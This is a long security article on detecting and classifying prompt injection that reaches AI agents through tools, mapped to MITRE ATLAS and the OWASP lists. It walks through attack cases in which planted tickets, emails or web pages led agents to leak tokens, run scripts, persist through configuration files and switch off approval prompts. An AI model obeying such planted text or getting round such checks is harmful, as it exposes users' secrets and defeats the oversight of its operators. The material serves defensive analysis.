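step:            2
source:          calendar entry, description field
source label:    outsiders can write
proposed call:   forward the budget file to an outside address
after cleaning:  look up Sarah's address
outcome:         call stopped, task continued
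```

This record contains evidence that an outsider's text led to a call, whereas a sequence rule relies only on the order of events. An analyst can compare the two calls without reading the whole trace. The record may point to a tool output near the true source, so the analyst should check the neighbouring outputs too. In the test with 19 adapted attacks, AgentSentry located the source of 17 to within one tool output.

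At the October false-positive rates, a company running 5,000 harmless tasks a day would get about 100 to 260 false alarms a day. Tasks longer than AgentDojo's would probably produce more. Many of these false alarms would do little harm to the user's work, since AgentSentry cleans the context and continues. The SOC could reserve urgent alerts for stopped calls that would have sent data out or moved money.

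### Checking actions in Chrome

Zhang and colleagues also ran AgentSentry on OpenClaw, but only with synthetic files and sandboxed tools. Google has added a simpler action check, the User Alignment Critic, to Chrome. Google describes it as a separate model, built with Gemini, that vets each action before it reaches the browser. It doesn't re-run the agent. According to Google Cloud, the critic reads only the proposed action's metadata, compares it with the user's goal, and vetoes the action if an injection has hijacked the agent.

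Keeping the web page away from the critic makes it harder for an attacker to inject instructions into the critic directly. But the critic then can't identify which text on the page caused the action, so a veto would alert the SOC to a suspicious action without showing its source. Google Cloud says it is launching features that give IT managers more visibility into agents. These would be most useful to a SOC if they exported each veto with the session ID and the page's URL, so an analyst could find the payload and check which other agents had read it.

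## How MITRE ATLAS classifies injection through tools

A SOC that has confirmed an injection needs to record it in terms that other teams can search. ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems) provides these terms by giving each kind of attack step a name and a number. Without them, "Copilot leaked a file because of an email" and "Cursor posted our tokens on a ticket" sound unrelated, even though the attacks share several steps.

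### How the catalogue is organised

ATLAS follows the design of ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer systems. A tactic is what the attacker is trying to achieve at one stage, such as getting into a system or stealing data. A technique is a way of achieving it. Fourteen of the 16 tactics in ATLAS correspond to tactics in ATT&CK. The other two, AI Model Access and AI Attack Staging, cover gaining access to a model and preparing an attack on it.

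MITRE ATLAS classifies prompt injection as technique AML.T0051, or T0051 for short, and indirect prompt injection as sub-technique T0051.001. Tactic codes begin with TA, mitigation (defence) codes with M, and case study codes with CS.

One technique can fall under several tactics. In the Jira ticket attack, MITRE lists the agent's tool calls (T0053) under Privilege Escalation because they gave an outsider access to an employee's data. In the OpenClaw attack, it lists the same technique under Execution. An incident record should therefore include the tactic as well as the technique.

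The July 2026 ATLAS data file appears to be the latest release as of early December. It contains 37 mitigations and 68 case studies. MITRE classes 50 of these case studies as exercises, mostly attacks that researchers staged, and 18 as incidents. MITRE added or revised entries every month from January to July, so a team should check for a newer file before relying on the details.

### Direct, indirect and triggered injection

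MITRE added prompt injection to ATLAS in October 2023 and now divides it into three forms. Direct injection (T0051.000) and indirect injection (T0051.001) have their usual meanings. In triggered injection (T0051.002), the prompt is set off by a user's action or an event in the victim's systems, such as an incoming email that starts an agent.

MITRE defines the indirect form by where the text comes from and the triggered form by what sets it off, so many attacks fit both. It coded EchoLeak as triggered because Copilot retrieved the email when the employee asked a question. It coded the Jira attack as indirect, although that payload also took effect when an employee asked an AI model for help. A SOC that searched its records for T0051.001 alone would miss attacks like EchoLeak, so it should search for T0051 and all three forms.

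In practice, MITRE applies the direct category more broadly than the term's usual meaning. After HiddenLayer's script added instructions to OpenClaw's HEARTBEAT.md file, the agent loaded them into its system prompt. MITRE coded this step as direct, even though the user had typed nothing malicious. It also coded a Pillar Security attack as direct, in which the instructions were hidden in the rules files of coding assistants. But when Invariant Labs hid instructions in the description of an MCP tool, which an application also loads before the user's request, MITRE coded the injection as indirect. A company that wants consistent records will need its own written rule for such cases.

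### How the text reached the agent

T0051 covers the moment when the model follows the injected text. Other techniques cover how the text got there. In its July revision of T0099, MITRE explains how to choose between four of them:

| How the text arrived | Technique | Maturity rating |
|---|---|---|
| An honest tool returned poisoned data from a source it normally uses | T0099, AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning | Feasible |
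| An outsider submitted it through an application open to the public | T0093, Prompt Infiltration via Public-Facing Application | Demonstrated |
| The agent fetched it from the attacker's website | T0078, Drive-by Compromise | Demonstrated |
| A malicious tool added it to its own response | T0110.002, AI Agent Tool Poisoning: Runtime Response | Feasible |

T0099 and T0093 can apply to the same attack. For example, a customer's ticket enters through a public form (T0093) and then sits in a database that the agent's tool reads (T0099). T0093 counts email and shared documents as public-facing applications, so it covers EchoLeak. T0078 normally replaces T0099 when the agent reads a page on the attacker's own website.

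T0110.002 applies only if the tool itself is malicious or compromised, for example if a database server's operator adds instructions to its results. It doesn't apply if the server returns, unchanged, a ticket that already contained injected instructions. The agent trace could look identical in both cases, so an analyst should compare the tool output with the original database row.

One of T0110's two other forms is Definition and Instructions (T0110.000), in which the attacker poisons the text that explains a tool to the model. This can work even if the agent never calls the tool, because the model's context may include the descriptions of every connected tool. In one version, which MITRE calls "tool shadowing", one tool's description changes how the agent uses another.

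In Implementation (T0110.001), the attacker changes the tool's code and doesn't need to influence the model. In 2025 someone posing as the email service Postmark published a package named postmark-mcp. Once it had more than 1,000 downloads a week, they released a version that secretly copied every email to their own address. An injection detector would have found no injected text, and re-running the agent as AgentSentry does would have produced the same correct call. The mail server's log is a better place to look, since it should list the extra recipient.

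Text that an attacker posts on someone else's website, such as a comment, is harder to classify. The guidance in T0099 mentions only websites that the attacker controls, but T0078's definition covers any website that contains an injection. T0078 is therefore the better choice, with a note of who owns the site.

MITRE tags each technique with the kinds of system it applies to. T0078, the main technique for malicious web pages, has only the "Enterprise" tag, so a team that filters the catalogue for "Agentic AI" will miss it.

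T0099 covers false information as well as instructions, so it would fit the wrong payment details for "Doctor John" better than T0051, which would not apply because the model isn't following a malicious prompt. In a 2024 demonstration, Zenity sent Microsoft 365 Copilot an email containing both false bank details for a supplier and instructions to rely on that email alone. An employee who asked Copilot where to send a payment would have received the attacker's account number, with a convincing citation.

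### What the agent did next

AI Agent Tool Invocation (T0053) applies when an attacker gets an agent to use its tools. More specific techniques describe the result. The technique is T0085.001 if the agent uses a tool to collect business data, T0098 if it collects passwords or keys, and T0101 if it deletes data.

ATLAS has separate techniques for sending data out through a tool (T0086) and through the way an application displays the model's answer (T0077). The Supabase attack used the first and EchoLeak used the second. The difference affects which logs a SOC needs, because only T0086 always involves a tool call.

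Two techniques cover lasting changes to an agent. Context Poisoning (T0080) has one sub-technique for stored memories and another for conversation threads. Modify AI Agent Configuration (T0081) covers changes to settings, connected tools or files that feed the system prompt. The distinction helps with clean-up, since the SOC may have to restore the agent's memory after the first and its configuration files after the second.

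T0108, "AI Agent", describes an agent that regularly fetches and carries out an attacker's orders. MITRE lists it under the Command and Control tactic. An attacker can use T0080 or T0081 to keep control of the agent.

### How MITRE added the agent techniques

Most of these techniques are recent. In September 2025, MITRE's *Updates* (2025) announced a set of agent techniques developed with Zenity. In the July 2026 file, seven techniques (T0080 to T0086) and seven sub-techniques have a creation date of 30 September 2025.

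More techniques followed within two months, including T0093, triggered injection, and T0099. Zenity's work probably influenced some of these too. On 7 November, MITRE published a case study of Zenity's attack on a Copilot Studio agent. It classified the attack under T0093, which it had created nine days earlier, and triggered injection, which it had created three days earlier. The technique entries don't list contributors, so it isn't clear which of the later ones Zenity helped to write.

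MITRE added T0108 in January 2026 and tool poisoning in March, then split tool poisoning into its three forms in July. Since September 2025, the number of case studies has risen from 33 to 68 and the number of mitigations from 26 to 37.

This growth can distort a company's statistics. An analyst who recorded an attack like EchoLeak in June 2025 could not have used T0093, which did not exist yet. A chart of T0093 incidents would show a rise from zero in late 2025 even if the number of attacks had stayed the same. Teams should record the ATLAS version with each incident and recode old incidents before comparing years.

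### The three attacks, coded

MITRE has classified EchoLeak (CS0059) and HiddenLayer's attack on OpenClaw (CS0051), but none of its 68 case studies covers the Supabase attack. The codes below for the Supabase attack are unofficial, and most of them come from MITRE's classification of the similar Jira attack (CS0039).

| Stage | EchoLeak (official) | Supabase (unofficial) | OpenClaw (official) |
|---|---|---|---|
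| Studying the target | None | None | T0095.000: finds the agent's code; T0002.002: obtains configuration files; T0069.000 and T0069.001: identify its control markers |
| Preparing the attack | T0065: writes the payload; T0066: makes it likely to be retrieved; T0079: sets up a server | T0065: writes the payload | T0065 (twice): writes two payloads; T0008: acquires a domain; T0079: puts the files online |
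| Disguising it | T0068: uses ordinary business language | None | T0074: uses an official-looking domain |
| Delivering it | T0093: sends the email; T0070: gets it into Copilot's search data | T0093: files the ticket; T0099: leaves it in the database | T0078: the agent fetches the page |
| The model follows it | T0051.002: triggered injection | T0051.001: indirect injection | T0051.001: indirect injection; T0054: imitates the model's reasoning |
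| The agent uses its access | T0085.000: retrieves private data | T0053: runs SQL; T0098: reads the tokens | T0053: runs the script |
| The attacker keeps control | None | None | T0081: changes HEARTBEAT.md; T0051.000: the system prompt carries the instructions; T0080.001: affects new conversations; T0108: the agent takes orders |
| Data leaves | T0067: hides the source; T0077: displays an image; T0025: sends the request through Teams | T0086: posts the tokens on the ticket | None |
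| Harm | T0048: exposes business data | None | T0112.000: the user loses control of the agent |

The Supabase column differs from the Jira coding in two main ways. It uses T0098 because the agent took secret keys, whereas the Jira agent took details from other customers' tickets. It also adds T0099, which the July guidance allows alongside T0093. The column uses T0086 for a message on the company's own support system, although the technique's definition refers to a location the attacker controls, because MITRE used it for the reply on the Jira ticket, which the outsider could read in the same way.

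The victim can't see the first three steps in the EchoLeak coding or the first eight in the OpenClaw coding, because they happen before anything reaches its systems. A SOC that measured detection as a share of all coded steps would therefore score badly on OpenClaw even if it caught every step it could see.

MITRE's coding also leaves out a step of HiddenLayer's attack, in which the hijacked agent sent out the file containing its keys. T0083, which covers credentials in an agent's configuration, and T0086 would fit this theft. For EchoLeak, MITRE writes that the email caused Copilot to search the user's Microsoft 365 data. Ravia's account is narrower, since it says the attacker could take only what was in the context at that moment. An investigator estimating what leaked should use the original account of the attack rather than MITRE's summary.

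MITRE can take a long time to add new attacks to ATLAS. It added the OpenClaw case three days after the case's listed date of 3 February 2026, but it did not add EchoLeak until June 2026, a year after Aim published its account. An attack that is missing from ATLAS may therefore not be new.

### MITRE's investigation of OpenClaw

Sundar (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques*, announced the results of a wider study that February. The team mapped OpenClaw incidents to ATLAS techniques, diagrammed the order of the steps, and looked for "chokepoint techniques" that attackers rely on. Blocking one should stop several different attacks. The announcement does not name the chokepoints.

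Four OpenClaw case studies that MITRE added three days before the announcement give some indication of what they might be:

- In CS0048, a researcher found OpenClaw control panels exposed on the internet and had an agent run commands by typing to it.
- In CS0049, the same researcher published a poisoned add-on whose instructions led an agent to run a command.
- In CS0050, a link stole the user's access token, and a script then used it to run commands on the computer.
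- CS0051 is HiddenLayer's web page.

The four attackers got in by different routes, and only the second and fourth used indirect injection, but all of them ended up running commands through OpenClaw's tools or its gateway. Restricting those commands would therefore be a good place to start, although this conclusion comes from the four cases, not from MITRE's list of chokepoints.

Asking the user to approve each command would not be enough. In CS0050, the script turned off the approval requests before it ran anything. In CS0049, the user could have refused the request, but the address in the command resembled that of the official add-on site. The researcher recorded 16 users who downloaded and ran the add-on in its first eight hours. A sandbox would limit the damage from a mistaken approval, provided that the agent can't change the sandbox settings the way the script in CS0050 did.

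### Maturity ratings and live attacks

Each technique has a maturity rating based on the evidence behind it. MITRE defines the lowest rating, Feasible, to mean that the technique has worked in a research or academic setting. In the July file, Demonstrated generally means that researchers have used the technique against a realistic system, and Realized generally means that real attackers have used it.

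MITRE rates prompt injection overall as Realized, but its indirect form as only Demonstrated. The parent technique appears to take the highest rating among its forms, and direct injection is rated Realized.

The case studies help explain the lower rating. EchoLeak, the Jira attack, OpenClaw and the other clear examples of indirect injection are all exercises. The closest thing to a real incident is Check Point's malware prototype, whose injected instructions failed in testing.

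But a failed attempt seems to be enough for a Realized rating elsewhere in the catalogue. MITRE gives that rating to destroying data through an agent's tools (T0101), and only one of MITRE's 18 incidents fits. In July 2025, someone added code to Amazon's Q extension for programmers that would have started an agent with instructions to delete files and cloud resources. Amazon distributed the altered extension, but a syntax error kept the code from running.

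By that standard, indirect injection should be rated Realized too. The payloads that Zscaler and Barracuda found were real attempts, and the malicious AGENTS.md file that Forever Security found had reached a customer's computer. MITRE last revised its entry for indirect injection in May, before any of these reports. If MITRE wants confirmed harm to a victim before it changes the rating, Demonstrated is easier to defend.

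Other ratings also look out of date. MITRE rates phishing with deepfakes only Feasible, although its entry cites a case in which a fake executive on a video call reportedly cost an engineering firm $25 million. MITRE also rates T0099 only Feasible, though the Jira attack appears to fit its definition and targeted a commercial product.

A security team therefore shouldn't use the ratings to decide which attacks to ignore. Each rating reflects the evidence MITRE had accepted when it last edited the entry, not how likely the attack is. A company can judge its risk better by looking at what outsiders can write to its own agents.

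### What the mitigations would have changed

MITRE's mitigations include many of the defences that researchers have tested against these attacks. Generative AI Guardrails (M0020) covers detectors and checks on tool calls. Input and Output Validation (M0033) includes enforcing a fixed data format, as Yu and colleagues' ParseData does. MITRE recommends running this validation outside the agent, where a hijacked agent would find it harder to bypass.

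The permission rules would have helped in some attacks but not others. M0026 recommends giving a privileged agent only the access it needs for its task. Cursor's connection to Supabase broke this rule, since listing support tickets doesn't require access to every customer's secret keys. M0027 recommends giving an agent that acts for one person no permissions that the person lacks. EchoLeak worked even though Copilot already searched with the employee's own permissions.

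Memory Hardening (M0031) would have made an attack like the one on OpenClaw easier to clean up. MITRE recommends keeping a history of the agent's memory and watching for unusually frequent updates or repeated updates by the agent itself. But HiddenLayer's script changed a configuration file, so a company would need to apply the same controls to that file.

ATLAS's mitigation entries don't rate how well each defence works. M0021, for example, recommends telling the model to treat outside content as untrusted data, but similar warnings at Supabase reduced the risk without removing it. M0020 recommends screening for injections, but detectors' performance varied widely in Liu's tests. Having a control for every relevant mitigation is therefore weak evidence that an agent is safe.

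### Using ATLAS for detection

ATT&CK now gives defenders much more help with detection than ATLAS does. ThaiCERT's *MITRE Releases ATT&CK Framework Version 18 with Enhanced Threat Detection* (2025) reported that ATT&CK added detection strategies and analytics that October. A detection strategy describes a general approach to finding a technique, and an analytic gives the detection logic for a particular platform, such as Windows.

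A year later, MITRE's *Updates* (2026) listed 703 detection strategies and 1,770 analytics in ATT&CK's Enterprise section, which covers ordinary company systems. That is nearly one strategy for each of the section's 706 techniques and sub-techniques. The section also has 106 data components, which are types of evidence such as process creation or file modification.

ATLAS does not appear to have anything comparable. Each technique entry lists a description, maturity, platforms and any matching ATT&CK technique, but has no field for the logs to collect or the pattern to search for. The closest equivalents are the logging advice in AML.M0024 and scattered suggestions such as watching for unusual memory updates.

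Some ATLAS techniques link to ATT&CK, where a SOC can look for a detection strategy. For example, Drive-by Compromise links to T1189. But in the OpenClaw coding, no step from the first injection to the loss of control has an ATT&CK counterpart.

A SOC can partly fill this gap by classifying what the computer did as well as what the agent did. HiddenLayer's attack ran a shell script, which ATT&CK covers under T1059, Command and Scripting Interpreter. ATLAS has a matching technique, T0050, but MITRE did not use it in the OpenClaw case. Adding T1059 to the incident would point an analyst to established ways of detecting suspicious shells, while T0053 would show that an AI agent had started the shell. ATT&CK's October release also added techniques focused on AI, so teams should check both catalogues.

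For steps that involve only the agent, the SOC has to write its own rules. The definition of T0086 suggests looking for sensitive data in a tool's arguments and checking where the tool sends it. But it doesn't define "sensitive" or say how to recognise a location the attacker can read. The sequence rule for the Supabase attack answers those questions with labels that the company has to supply:

| Condition in the rule | ATLAS technique to record if the attack is real |
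|---|---|
| The agent read text that outsiders can write | T0093 or T0099 |
| The agent read private data | T0085.001, or T0098 for keys and passwords |
| The agent wrote to a place outsiders can read | T0086 |

Detection rules can't use ATLAS techniques as their conditions. T0053 means that an attacker caused a tool call, but a log records only that the call happened. A rule that added T0053 to every tool call would label an agent's normal calls as attacks. It is safer to label an alert "possible T0086" and confirm the code after someone has compared the call with the user's request.

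Codes can also make a SOC's detection look better than it is. Security teams often colour in a chart of the techniques their rules cover. A team could colour in T0051 on the basis of a simple phrase search, however many payloads the search missed. Sundar's research centre at MITRE found a similar problem with ATT&CK in a case study of 144 Sigma detections for Windows, where the technique mappings did not show the depth or quality of the detections. A chart would be more useful if it included each rule's detection and false-alarm rates on the company's own traffic.

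To measure those rates, a team needs attacks it can run safely. MITRE (2026) reported in May that its Secure AI project had started building some, beginning with prompt injection against companies' chatbots. The code lets a team choose which model to test. MITRE planned to publish it and connect it to Caldera, its software for simulating attacks. Attacks on a chatbot that only answers questions can't show whether a SOC would notice a stolen token or a changed HEARTBEAT.md file, so a company with more capable agents would have to add its own tests for T0053, T0081 and T0086.

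## How the OWASP lists classify injection through tools

ATLAS codes record what an attacker did. For the Supabase attack, they cover the planted ticket, the stolen tokens and the message that exposed them, but not the developers' mistake of connecting the agent through an account that could read every table. OWASP (the Open Worldwide Application Security Project), a nonprofit that publishes free guidance on secure software, covers such weaknesses in two lists. Its LLM Top 10 ranks the risks in applications built on language models, and its Agentic Top 10 covers applications built on agents.

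### A list for builders

OWASP (2026) wrote the LLM Top 10 for developers, software architects, security teams and security executives. The guide explains each risk, gives attack scenarios and recommends defences. It has no legal force, but Respan (2026), a company that sells tools for testing AI agents, notes that auditors and corporate buyers treat OWASP's documents as a baseline. So a company may have to explain to a customer how it handles a listed risk such as "LLM03", even if no one has attacked its product.

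OWASP's prompt injection entry, LLM01, can also apply when there is no attacker. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, OWASP counts any input that changes a model's behaviour in a way the developer did not intend as prompt injection, even if it comes from a legitimate user. If an employee asks an assistant to summarise an old memo and the assistant carries out an instruction that a colleague wrote in it for human readers, LLM01 applies but MITRE's T0051 does not, because nobody was attacking.

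The current edition is dated 3 August 2026. Eight of the ten risks have different numbers from the previous edition:

| 2026 number | Risk | 2025 number |
|---|---|---|
| LLM01 | Prompt Injection | LLM01 |
| LLM02 | Sensitive Information Disclosure | LLM02 |
| LLM03 | Excessive Agency | LLM06 |
| LLM04 | Supply Chain | LLM03 |
| LLM05 | Data and Model Poisoning | LLM04 |
| LLM06 | Unbounded Consumption | LLM10 |
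| LLM07 | Misinformation | LLM09 |
| LLM08 | Hidden Context Exposure | LLM07, as System Prompt Leakage |
| LLM09 | Vector and Embedding Weaknesses | LLM08 |
| LLM10 | Improper Output Handling | LLM05 |

SC Media gives this order in an article produced with OWASP. The table in Cyber Security News' *OWASP Releases GenAI LLM Top 10 2026* gives a different order, with output handling sixth, although the article's text puts it tenth. OWASP's document is a more reliable source for the numbers than news coverage.

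### From LLM01 to the other entries

According to Respan's summary of the LLM01 entry, an injection can arrive in a tool output, a retrieved document, an image, a sound recording or the agent's memory. The text doesn't have to come from the user or be visible to a person. OWASP classifies both direct and indirect injection as LLM01, so analysts need the ATLAS sub-techniques to tell them apart.

An injection usually does damage through a second weakness, which has its own entry. Excessive Agency (LLM03) covers agents with more tools, permissions or autonomy than their job requires. One of Respan's examples is an integration that only needs to read a database but connects with an account that can also change and delete data. Cursor's connection to Supabase had the same fault. OpenClaw had all three excesses when HiddenLayer attacked it, because it could run any command with the user's full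 access and without asking first.

Sensitive Information Disclosure (LLM02) covers secrets that leak through the model's answer, the arguments of a tool call, a log or the model's written reasoning. In the Supabase attack, the tokens leaked through a tool call's arguments. The entry would also apply to the SOC if it logged those arguments without redacting them and let too many people read them.

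EchoLeak relied on Improper Output Handling (LLM10), in which an application passes a model's output to another component without checking it properly. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) reports that the entry now explicitly covers software that automatically loads outside resources mentioned in an answer. Copilot's page loaded EchoLeak's image this way. OWASP moved the entry from fifth place to tenth even as it widened it, but a low-ranked weakness can still be harmful in a particular product.

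Hidden Context Exposure (LLM08) covers leaks of material that the application puts in the context but does not show to the user, such as the system prompt and tool descriptions. Most of the data-stealing payloads that Khodayari and colleagues found on the web asked only for the system prompt, so they belong in this category. The harm depends on what the leaked prompt contains, which may be only a request to be polite or may include a password. OWASP advises developers to assume that outsiders can discover the hidden context and to keep secrets out of it.

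Vector and Embedding Weaknesses (LLM09) covers attacks on the search step in RAG. Before the model had followed any instruction, Aim exploited this step with a long email written to match many different office questions.

The false payment details for "Doctor John" are harder to classify. LLM01 fits if an analyst reads "input that changes the model's behaviour" broadly. Misinformation (LLM07) also fits, because OWASP includes misleading output that an automated system acts on. The usual advice for LLM07 is to base answers on authoritative sources, but the agent had looked the address up in a source it trusted. LLM01 more directly addresses the cause, which was that an outsider could write to that source.

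### What to do about a model that can be fooled

OWASP's central advice is to design the application so that "nothing important breaks" when an attacker fools the model. Several practitioners supported this in interviews with the security company ReversingLabs. Dave Hayes of FusionAuth, which sells login software, argued that developers can set exact limits on a model's permissions even though nobody can guarantee its behaviour. For example, an agent whose credentials give it access to only one customer's record can leak only that record.

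Larry Maccherone, the founder of Lumenize, agreed with the principle but expected companies to respond by adding more approval steps and policy checks. Maccherone objects to these because an agent's behaviour is new on every run, so nobody can review it in advance, and because an agent with very little freedom can't find and repair its own faults. Maccherone would focus on noticing failures quickly and tracing their causes.

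Hayes is more convincing on theft and payments, because detecting a stolen key quickly doesn't recover it. Maccherone's point applies better to agents whose work varies too much for a short list of permissions, such as coding agents. Both approaches depend on the agent trace, to find permissions the agent never uses or to find the cause of a failure.

### How OWASP combined votes with incidents

OWASP ranked earlier editions entirely by the votes of practitioners. For 2026 it also collected 7,714 incident records from public vulnerability databases and a database of harm caused by AI. ReversingLabs reports that classifiers built by the project read the records and found enough detail to sort 6,639 of them, or 86%. OWASP then gave the vote three-quarters of the weight:

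final score = ¾ × vote + ¼ × incident record

The project leaders wanted the incidents to be able to move an entry when they differed sharply from the vote, but didn't want one year of imperfect data to overrule hundreds of experts. Misinformation, for example, ranked near the bottom in the vote but near the top in the incidents, and finished seventh, two places higher than before.

Prompt injection, by contrast, came first in the vote but would not have made the top ten on incidents alone. Averaging the two ranks, with a weight of ¾ for the vote and ¼ for incidents, would probably have moved it out of first place. Its average would have been at least ¾ × 1 + ¼ × 11 = 3.5, whereas a risk that came second on both measures would have averaged 2. Sensitive Information Disclosure may have been such a risk, since it finished second and its vote and incident record agreed closely.

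The published order makes more sense if OWASP averaged scores. In an invented example, prompt injection scores 10 out of 10 in the vote and 1 on incidents, while information disclosure scores 7 and 8. The totals are 7.75 and 7.25, so prompt injection stays first. A large enough lead in the vote can therefore outweigh a very low incident score.

### Why the databases contain so few injections

OWASP's report, as quoted by Infosecurity Magazine, attributes the low count to defence: "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database". Invicti, which sells application security software, goes further and treats it as a sign that the defences are working.

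Some evidence supports OWASP's explanation that defensive work keeps the number of records low. Models resisted about 97% of the attempts in Gray Swan's contest, and Microsoft fixed EchoLeak before any known misuse. But EchoLeak still has an entry in the vulnerability databases, because researchers looked for the flaw and Microsoft fixed it. Such work adds records to a vulnerability database, so it can't explain why one has few. The explanation fits the database of harm better, because a blocked attack would leave no record there.

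The explanation also does not fit information disclosure well. Companies have fought data leaks for decades, and voters ranked them high, yet leaks are common in the incident record. Steve Wilson, who founded the list, told ReversingLabs that attackers are improving their injections faster than models are improving at detecting them. If that is right, a growing share of attacks should be getting through.

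The low count may also be roughly accurate, at least for now. Payloads on the public web are mostly harmless and few victims have been confirmed, which suggests that successful attacks are rare.

Victims may also fail to report injections because they don't notice them. EchoLeak and the Supabase attack, for example, would both have left records that looked normal. People notice misinformation more easily because they often see the wrong answer, which may be part of why it ranks so much higher in the data.

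Some injections may be in the databases under other names. Spain's INCIBE lists EchoLeak as command injection, but because the flaw could have disclosed information, a classifier that went by outcome would count it under LLM02. Vulnerability databases also list flaws in products, not attacks on the companies that use them, so a flaw that criminals used against a thousand companies could still be one record.

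Rarity and poor recording explain the low count better than defence does, but nobody has measured how much each contributes. Companies could find out by randomly sampling stored agent traces and checking every tool output that outsiders could write to. If attacks are rare, the sample will contain few payloads. If defences work, it will contain many payloads but few harmful calls after them. If attacks go unnoticed, it will contain harmful calls that never raised an alert. The sample would have to be large, since even a busy company may receive only a few payloads a day.

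Until someone does this, the first-place ranking is a judgement about exposure, not evidence of how often injections succeed. The judgement is reasonable because almost every agent reads text that outsiders can write, and an injection can trigger most of the other weaknesses on the list.

### The Agentic Top 10

OWASP (2025) released the Agentic Top 10 on 10 December 2025, with input from more than 100 security researchers and other specialists. Invicti explains how the two lists divide the subject. The LLM Top 10 treats the model as a component inside an application, and the Agentic Top 10 treats it as an actor that can call tools, keep memories and cause effects elsewhere. Six of the agentic entries matter most for injection through tools:

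- ASI01, Agent Goal Hijack, covers attacks that change what the agent is trying to do. Most indirect injections against agents start here.
- ASI02, Tool Misuse and Exploitation, covers harmful use of tools the agent is allowed to use, such as posting tokens on a support ticket.
- ASI03, Identity and Privilege Abuse, covers misuse of the accounts and permissions an agent holds. Cursor's use of service_role is an example.
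- ASI04, Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities, covers malicious or compromised tools and add-ons, such as the altered postmark-mcp package.
- ASI05, Unexpected Code Execution, covers agents that run an attacker's code, as OpenClaw did.
- ASI06, Memory and Context Poisoning, covers false or hostile text that an agent stores and uses again later.

The other four are insecure communication between agents (ASI07), failures that spread from one agent or system to others (ASI08), abuse of people's trust in an agent (ASI09), and rogue agents (ASI10). ASI09 would fit Zenity's demonstration in which Copilot gave an employee false bank details with a convincing citation.

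EchoLeak is a borderline case between the two lists. Copilot searched the employee's files, as an agent would, but it could not send an email. The data leaked through a fault in how the page displayed the answer, which the LLM list describes better. The agentic list is more informative for the Supabase and OpenClaw attacks because it separates tool misuse, excess privileges and code execution, which LLM03 combines. OWASP advises teams to read both lists.

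### Matching OWASP entries to ATLAS techniques

OWASP has two mappings of its own. Appendix A of the 2026 LLM Top 10 links all ten risks to nine other frameworks, including ATLAS, ATT&CK and the Agentic Top 10. Invicti notes that the appendix specifies the version of each framework it used. It may therefore not include recent changes to ATLAS, such as the three-way split of tool poisoning. OWASP's larger *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk* (2026), released in September, maps 51 risks from four lists to 25 frameworks.

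The table below is an unofficial mapping for injection through tools. It applies the definitions in the two OWASP lists to the ATLAS codes for the three attacks. A team that has to justify its tags to an auditor should check them against Appendix A.

| LLM Top 10 (2026) | Agentic Top 10 | ATLAS | Where it appears in the three attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM01 Prompt Injection | ASI01 | T0051 | All three: the model follows the outsider's text |
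| LLM01, where the text persists | ASI06 | T0080, T0081 | OpenClaw: the script changes HEARTBEAT.md |
| LLM02 Sensitive Information Disclosure | ASI02 or ASI03, if a tool or account exposed the data | T0085, T0098, T0086 | EchoLeak: internal data. Supabase: tokens. OpenClaw: the agent's keys |
| LLM03 Excessive Agency | ASI02, ASI03 | T0053 | Supabase: the agent runs SQL as service_role |
| LLM03 Excessive Agency | ASI05 | T0053 | OpenClaw: the agent runs a downloaded script |
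| LLM04 Supply Chain | ASI04 | T0110 | None |
| LLM08 Hidden Context Exposure | No close match | T0069 | None: OpenClaw's control markers were in public code |
| LLM09 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses | ASI06 | T0066, T0070 | EchoLeak: Copilot retrieves the email for many questions |
| LLM10 Improper Output Handling | No close match | T0077 | EchoLeak: the page loads an image from an address the model wrote |

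Few of these matches are exact. LLM03 describes a weakness and T0053 describes an attacker's action, so either can occur without the other. An agent with too many permissions has the LLM03 weakness even if nobody attacks it. If an attacker gets a well-restricted agent to make a call it is allowed to make, T0053 applies but LLM03 doesn't.

Automatic conversion from one catalogue to the other will therefore produce mistakes. *Framework Mapping and Comparison*, an independent mapping that predates the 2026 edition, pairs LLM01 with T0051, as the table does, but also with T0043, a technique for preparing adversarial data. If software added every paired code to each LLM01 alert, the records would list steps as observed when no one had seen them.

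### Tagging one alert

Suppose the sequence rule for the Supabase attack raises an alert. At first the SOC knows only that an agent read support tickets, read the tokens table and then wrote to a ticket. An analyst opens the message the agent wrote and finds secret keys in it. This confirms LLM02, whatever the cause, and the SOC should start revoking the keys before tagging the alert any further.

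The analyst next checks the account and finds that the agent was using service_role for a job that required only a list of tickets. That confirms LLM03, which would stand even if the alert had turned out to be harmless. LLM01 and T0051.001 need more evidence, because a confused model could have posted the keys by accident. The analyst finds the customer's ticket in the trace, sees that it contains instructions to copy the tokens, and compares them with the developer's request. The record might then look like this:

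```
session:        the ID shared by all the tool calls
outcome:        agent followed the payload; tokens exposed

ATLAS, July 2026
  AML.T0093      ticket filed through the public form
  AML.T0099      ticket stored where the agent's tool reads it
  AML.T0051.001  agent followed the ticket
  AML.T0053      agent ran SQL for the attacker
  AML.T0098      agent read the tokens
  AML.T0086      agent posted them on the ticket

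OWASP LLM Top 10, 2026
  LLM01          outsider's text changed the agent's behaviour
  LLM02          secret keys reached a customer
  LLM03          account had access to every table

OWASP Agentic Top 10
  ASI01, ASI02, ASI03
```

The SOC can use the ATLAS tags T0093 and T0086 to search for other sessions in which a public form led to a suspicious write, and developers can use the OWASP tag LLM03 to find other agents that connect with service_role. If the incident record had only ATLAS codes, the company might block this attacker but leave the service_role account unchanged.

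As with ATLAS codes, each OWASP tag should include its edition. Respan points out that LLM06 meant Excessive Agency in the 2025 list and now means Unbounded Consumption. A developer who looked up an old "LLM06" finding in the new list would find advice about limiting requests and spending, and might never remove the permissions that caused the problem. The edition's year doesn't reliably show when an incident happened, because OWASP published the 2025 list in November 2024.

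OWASP tags incidents similarly in its quarterly roundups. The one for July to September 2026 matches each case to both lists and gives its CVE number if it has one. The cases are useful examples for training analysts. But OWASP selects them and describes an earlier roundup as not exhaustive, so analysts can't use the number of LLM01 tags to tell whether injections are becoming more common.

### What a responder still has to find out

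The tags in the example would be the same if the agent had exposed one expired test key instead of every customer's live token. They also don't identify the ticket that carried the payload, the customer who filed it, or anyone else who could have read the reply. The responder needs the agent trace to identify the ticket and the support system's records to identify the people.

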